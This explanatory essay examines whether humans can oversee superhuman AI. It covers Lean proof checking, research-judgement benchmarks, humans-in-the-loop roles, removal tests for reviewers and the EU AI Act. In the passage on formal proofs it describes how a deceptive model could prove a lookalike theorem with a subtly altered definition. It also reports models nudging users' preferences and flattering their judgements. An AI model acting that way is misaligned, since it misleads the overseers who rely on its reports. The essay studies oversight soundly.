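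Chess suggests that a person who plays worse than a machine can still know something useful about where it goes wrong, but that this knowledge loses its value as the machine's weaknesses disappear. Teams of humans and computers stayed ahead of computers alone for roughly two decades after Deep Blue, but chess programs improved gradually. Language models are improving much faster, so their overseers may have far less time before their knowledge stops being useful.

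### When checking is easier than producing

Many plans for overseeing superhuman models depend on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. Someone stuck on a crossword clue often recognises the answer as soon as a friend suggests it. They can check it against the clue and the crossing letters, even though the friend is better at crosswords.

But this only works when an answer comes with evidence that a weaker checker can test. In chess, anyone who knows the rules can check a forced checkmate in three moves by going through the replies. To confirm that a program's quiet move is slightly better than the alternatives, however, a checker would have to examine those alternatives about as deeply as the program did.

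It's also hard to check that something is absent. To show that a program has no backdoor, an inspector has to rule out every place one could be, while someone hiding a backdoor needs only one good hiding place. A weak inspector may be able to confirm a backdoor once someone points to it, as a judge in a debate can confirm a flaw, but someone has to find it first.

### Seventeen million lines

Mathematics shows how far checking can go under the best conditions. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps. In Lean, the most widely used system for this, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows.

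People already struggled to check long proofs before AI wrote any. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof had about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation, and the referees eventually said they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all the calculations. Hales and many colleagues turned it into a formal proof, which a computer finished checking in 2014.

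On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, written with Claude. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history by a forensic psychiatrist who uses Lean, reports that the release consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean and a four-page note. In the note, Alpöge admitted to not yet having mastered the mathematics around the argument. Dozens of people rebuilt the proof on their own computers, and several independently written checkers accepted it. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified that the proof was correct, although nobody had yet written out the argument for people to read.

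People don't need to follow a proof to know that it's correct, but they do need to check that it proves what they think it proves. According to Lean's manual, the software's check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches its intended meaning. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had checked this years before. The proof used a definition from Lean's public library, and independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement.

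Even a short statement can contain an error that is easy to miss. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The function is undefined at 1, but Lean assigns it a value there for technical reasons, and an early version of the formal statement didn't exclude that point. Fukui explains that if Lean's value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false, and a correct proof of that would have revealed nothing about the real one. Two mathematicians showed that the value was about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point.

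A formal statement is harder to check when nobody has agreed on one beforehand. In 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of five physicists and mathematicians a machine-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

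That took weeks, not a day. On 3 November Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the definitions with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work on which the proof rests, an omission that no proof checker would have detected. The five had to know what the theory was supposed to be, but none of them had to be better than OpenAI's model at proving theorems.

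This is probably the best example so far of people usefully overseeing superhuman work. In most teams that failed, people had to judge each answer themselves. Here the kernel checked the proof, and people read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are much shorter. That reading needn't take longer just because a proof is longer.

Someone still has to do the checking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with some Lean code, but nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-written code needs before anyone can rely on it. The post also mentions an error in Lean's kernel, one reason independent checkers are useful. Fukui adds that a statement deserves more scrutiny when the proof's own author wrote it. A deceptive model could exploit this by proving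 a theorem that looks like a famous one but uses a slightly different definition.

Most work doesn't allow anything like this. A bank could state formally that a program must never charge a customer twice, and a model could prove that its program satisfies the rule. But nobody knows how to state formally that an experiment is worth doing.

### Research judgement

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge that, using pairs of AI safety research proposals. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from one to five. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals where the researcher felt strongly and the scores differed by at least two points.

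The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, while other researchers agreed on an estimated 77%. Almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. So greater general ability hasn't obviously brought models closer to researchers' judgement.

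The human advantage is less certain than the 17-point gap makes it look. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. The 77% comes from selecting clear cases after people had discussed them, and the models had no discussion.

A more basic problem is that nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones led anywhere, so the test measures agreement with researchers, not whether the researchers were right. A model with worse judgement would score badly, but so would one with much better judgement that disagreed with them. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a different human standard. They gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions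 well but did far worse on concrete approaches. But published work also reflects what people thought worth doing, so a good idea that nobody tried would count against the model.

Models do much better when an experiment decides the result. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The models and experts chose the experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert's result with less than half the computing time (a 2.3-fold reduction, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Anthropic similarly found that AI agents developed better remedies for ten measurable alignment failures in AI models than 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't improve the agents' results.

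*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Models thus do better than people when ideas are judged by experiment, while people seem to do better when the judges are human. People may really be better at choosing what to study, or a test based on human preferences may favour humans. An organisation could find out by funding some projects that researchers prefer and some that models prefer, then comparing the results after a few years, but by then the models would be several generations out of date.

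For now, it would be reckless to let models choose which safety research to do when they agree with experienced researchers only slightly more often than chance. But the evidence doesn't show that researchers could supervise a model whose judgement is better than their own. They would often disagree with it, and neither side could quickly prove the other wrong.

### What survives a growing gap

The teams that did well in earlier experiments usually had at least one of four advantages: people knew something the model didn't, found out afterwards who had been right, could tell which answers to doubt, or could check the output directly. Some of these advantages are likely to weaken much more than others as models improve.

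Separate knowledge may not stay useful if someone could give it to the model. The radiologists in one study could use clinical histories that the AI had never seen, but a hospital could add those histories to the AI's input. The chess players discovered that knowing where a model tends to go wrong helps only as long as the model has that weakness. The Yang–Mills committee's knowledge of what a theorem was supposed to mean has stayed more useful, even with a model that could prove things the committee couldn't.

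Overseers can learn from feedback even when the model is more capable than they are, as long as they can observe the outcome, such as whether a patient recovers or a bridge stands. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, which suggested that teams do better with feedback, is therefore encouraging for work with quick and visible results. It's less encouraging for research plans that take years, or for deception that nobody uncovers. Lessons about one model also may not apply to its replacement. A reviewer who has learned over six months that a coding agent mishandles dates may keep looking for that mistake after a new model has stopped making it, and miss a new one.

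Confidence scores become less useful for finding mistakes as mistakes become rarer, even if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones equally well. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose a model with the same AUROC is right 99% of the time, and its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Out of 1,000 answers, ten would be wrong, and a reviewer would have to check nearly 200 of the least confident answers to see about five of those mistakes. If the model were right only 65% of the time, more than half of the 300 least confident answers would be wrong. Checking the better model's answers for mistakes is much more tedious, and tedium is one reason people miss them.

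Oversight holds up best when a model's output can be checked, because checking need not get harder as models become more capable. The same proof-checking kernel can check a student's exercise and a proof that no human has read. An organisation that can choose should often prefer a slower model that provides proofs, tests or other evidence with its work to a faster one that provides only an answer. But it still needs people who understand what the evidence is supposed to establish, and they may become scarce if models do all the work that people used to learn this from.

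## Decide what only people can supply

An overseer who is right less often than a model, and who rarely knows when the model is wrong, can't justify their role by correcting it. They might still be needed to tell it what people want, just as a wedding planner who knows far more than a couple about caterers and marquees still has to ask them whom to invite.

In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) say that policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely explain what that person is for. The paper describes nine possible roles, and correcting the system is only one. A person might instead take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for its decisions, accept liability, or deliberately slow things down. The number of cases handled would be a poor measure of someone whose job is to slow the system down.

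A person could still contribute to the work of a more accurate model by having information it lacks, by choosing its objective, or by having the authority to decide and answering for the result.

### Facts the model doesn't have

Software that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that surgeons can give the patient blood. Crootof and colleagues point out that its estimate will be wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions or in a clinic that has no blood. A doctor who knows this can improve on the estimate even if they are much worse than the software at calculating risk.

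But a question on the admission form would give the software the same fact. As models gain access to more messages, records and cameras, they will probably learn many of the facts that only staff know today. The doctor's contribution will last longer if it depends on things that people can't or won't write down in advance. For example, a patient who is afraid to go home may tell a nurse she trusts but never tell a computer.

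For now, knowing the subject seems to help people who direct AI agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rate how well each user understood the task, rather than how well they could program. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which bookkeeping rules a program had to follow.

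Evidence such as passing tests confirmed success in 15% of sessions with novices, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or better. People in software jobs did only slightly better than everyone else (30% compared with 26%). However, a model judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the transcript, so people who explain themselves clearly may have both looked more expert and gotten better results. Most of the improvement was between novice and intermediate users, so a moderate understanding may be enough.

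Professionals learn much of what they know from each other. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) worries that they will ask their colleagues less often once an AI gives them a confident answer. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, so a doctor is more likely to hear that they are wrong from a colleague than from a model.

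### Deciding what to aim for

Jain and colleagues argue that people will keep one advantage over AI however capable models become, because people are "definitionally more accurate" on questions about human preferences. If you would rather have a small flat with a garden than a large one without, a model that predicts the opposite is wrong, no matter how much it knows about flats.

In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Clients and architects divide their work in much the same way, and the arrangement seems sensible for a superhuman model too. But the analysis left out sessions that ran without a user present, which are a substantial share of Claude Code's use.

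If a model can predict what people want, asking them every time wastes effort. Jain and colleagues accept that models could become quite good at this, but doubt that they could do it in completely new situations without consulting people, partly because human values keep changing. This is a good reason to consult people regularly, but not to have a person approve every decision. If a model predicts people's choices correctly 98% of the time, comparing its predictions with people's choices on 400 randomly selected decisions would measure its accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points.

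The argument from definition also applies only to a person's own preferences. When a freelance rater in Leeds judges which answer a farmer in Kenya would find more useful, the rater is making a prediction, as the model is, and the model's may be better. Crootof and colleagues call one of their nine roles the "stand-in", partly because the person in the loop may represent other people and their values. A stand-in who has never met or asked those people has no special authority about what they want.

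Models can also influence the preferences that users give them. The specialists who analysed data with an AI agent usually chose the option it favoured, and few mentioned the agent when they explained why. The 70% figure for planning decisions may therefore overstate how much users control, since a transcript can show who announced a decision but often not who gave them the idea.

Something similar happens with simple risk scores. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions about bail and sentencing. When they saw a score for the defendant's risk, they gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. Even a perfectly accurate score can have this effect, because it draws attention to one aim of sentencing at the expense of others.

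An organisation can look for this influence by recording what people want before they see the model's proposal, then asking again afterwards and some months later. This will show whether their minds changed, but it won't stop the model from changing them. People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, so the organisation would also need to vary the proposals at random to find out whether people end up wanting whatever the model proposes.

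A model that knows exactly what people want may still serve someone else's interests. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could weaken the ways people control institutions, such as voting and consumer choice, as it replaces human work and thought. A company that doesn't need people as workers or customers could ignore their wishes even if its model predicted them perfectly.

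### Someone to answer for the decision

Most people would object to a court replacing its judges with software, even if it predicted the judges' verdicts perfectly. One reason is that a judge lives under the same law as the defendant and could stand trial before another judge. A judge can also give reasons, which the defendant can challenge on appeal. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more.

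However, the person who signs a decision may have had little control over it. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The screen showed which station was steering in such small type that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong station. According to Crootof and colleagues, the navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

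Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that these policies make this kind of blame-shifting easier. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective faced discipline. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but can hardly be held responsible for the decision to use such an unreliable system.

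A reviewer has real authority only if they have the time and information to judge a case and can refuse without suffering for it. Liability rules could make refusing risky. Crootof and colleagues discuss the possibility that following a medical AI will become the accepted standard of care. Doctors would still sign the decisions, but they would risk a lawsuit if they overruled the AI and the patient came to harm.

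Several legal scholars would therefore shift responsibility away from the human reviewer. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out that failures are often outside the reviewer's control and argues that the law should avoid making reviewers scapegoats. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability to people outside the loop, since the companies that create AI products make many of the choices that lead to harm. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop*, concludes that overseeing high-risk systems is too big a task to leave solely to the judges who use them.

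Green proposes institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, a government agency would have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that any human oversight the agency relies on works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This would put responsibility on the people who choose the system, but it would be slow. Developers replace their models every few months, so someone would also have to decide which updates need a new approval.

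### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

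Automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act names, although anchoring and confirmation bias have also caused problems in experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provider's duty is to enable awareness of automation bias. A provider might try to comply with an on-screen warning. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, several notices warned raters that the AI's summary and evidence could mislead them and that its rating could be wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it.

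Article 14's requirements don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028. Organisations could use the delay to find out whether their overseers make any difference.

### Take the person away and see what changes

An organisation can use a removal test to find out whether human review makes a difference. It automatically approves the model's decisions in a random share of cases, while a person reviews the rest as usual. It then checks whether the results differ, and whether one group's results better serve the wishes of the people affected.

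Michigan did something like this by accident when its unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers probably helped, but the agency didn't choose their cases at random, so those cases may have been different to begin with. Even the reviewed accusations were wrong far too often to act on. Green advises improving such a system or no longer using it.

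Suppose a city council uses a model to write weekly home-care plans for older residents, and a caseworker normally reviews each plan. Over a year, the council randomly sends half of 4,000 plans to a caseworker and lets the other half take effect automatically. Beforehand, someone asks each resident what matters most to them, such as being dressed in time for church. Six months later, an interviewer who doesn't know whether a caseworker reviewed the plan checks whether it has allowed for what the resident said. The results might look like this.

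| | Caseworker reviews | Automatic approval | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident had an emergency hospital admission | 10.0% | 10.2% | −0.2 points (−2.1 to 1.7) |
| Plan fitted what mattered most to the resident | 78% | 71% | +7 points (4.3 to 9.7) |

If the council looked only at hospital admissions, it might conclude that the caseworkers were unnecessary, though it couldn't rule out that they prevent about two admissions per hundred residents. But their reviews made the plan fit the resident's wishes in about seven more cases per hundred.

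The council should then test a third arrangement, in which the model receives each resident's wishes before it writes the plan and no caseworker reviews the plan. If 78% of those plans also fit, the caseworkers were mainly passing on residents' wishes. The council would then need to keep asking residents what they want, but might not need anyone to check the plans.

A removal test needs many cases if reviewers seldom change anything. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, so approving all of them automatically would directly change what happens in only 3% of cases. The council could get a more precise estimate from the same number of plans by having caseworkers review them all and tossing the coin only to decide whether a change they want is made. If they wanted to change 12% of the plans, the margin of error on the seven-point difference would fall from 2.7 points to about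 1. But caseworkers would see half of their changes rejected at random, and might stop trying.

The test is suitable only for decisions that the law allows a machine to make and that someone can reverse. It is also little help in detecting very rare disasters, since 4,000 care plans may not include one.

A removal test can also miss the effect of expecting a check. If a train company removes ticket inspectors from a random half of its trains without telling anyone, passengers on those trains will still buy tickets. The company might conclude that inspectors make no difference, then lose a lot of money when it dismisses them all. Similarly, a model or a member of staff who behaves well because someone might be checking will behave well in both halves of the test.

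The test also can't show whether a decision is legitimate, meaning whoever made it had the right to. An accurate opinion poll might pick the same winner as an election, but it wouldn't give the winner the right to govern. The council could ask residents whether they mind that nobody read their plan, but the answers would show only how legitimate the arrangement seems to them. Crootof and colleagues warn that a human in the loop can make a decision seem more legitimate even if the reasons that person gives for it are inaccurate.

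### Who may hand decisions over

Anthropic's rules for its own models don't make human authority depend on people being right. In the January 2026 version of *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to avoid "undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI during the current phase". They give this priority over Claude's broader ethical principles because imperfect training could leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views. Claude should accept such oversight even when confident in its own reasoning, whereas the robot in the off-switch game stops deferring once it is confident enough.

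Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude shouldn't actively resist when people with the proper authority tell it to stop. This doesn't mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic, and Claude doesn't have to do whatever a user asks. The people with authority to stop Claude don't need to be better than it at its work, but they do need some way to notice that something has gone wrong. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

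The phrase "current phase" leaves open what should happen later, which AI leaders argued about in public in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

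Leaders of Anthropic's rivals spoke up for human control without naming the company. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he wrote that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their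 products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

In public, at least, these leaders disagree less than the headlines suggest. They all say people should stay in charge, and their companies all sell systems that do more and more without a person. Amodei's distinction works well for a self-driving car, because the passenger chooses the destination and elected politicians make the traffic laws, but less well for the council's care plans. Writing one plan is a task, but a model that writes all 4,000 and decides who gets fewer hours when money is short is making council policy. To stay in charge, the councillors would have to set the rules for sharing out those hours themselves. They would also need enough people who still know how to write a care plan, so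 that they could take the work back from the model.
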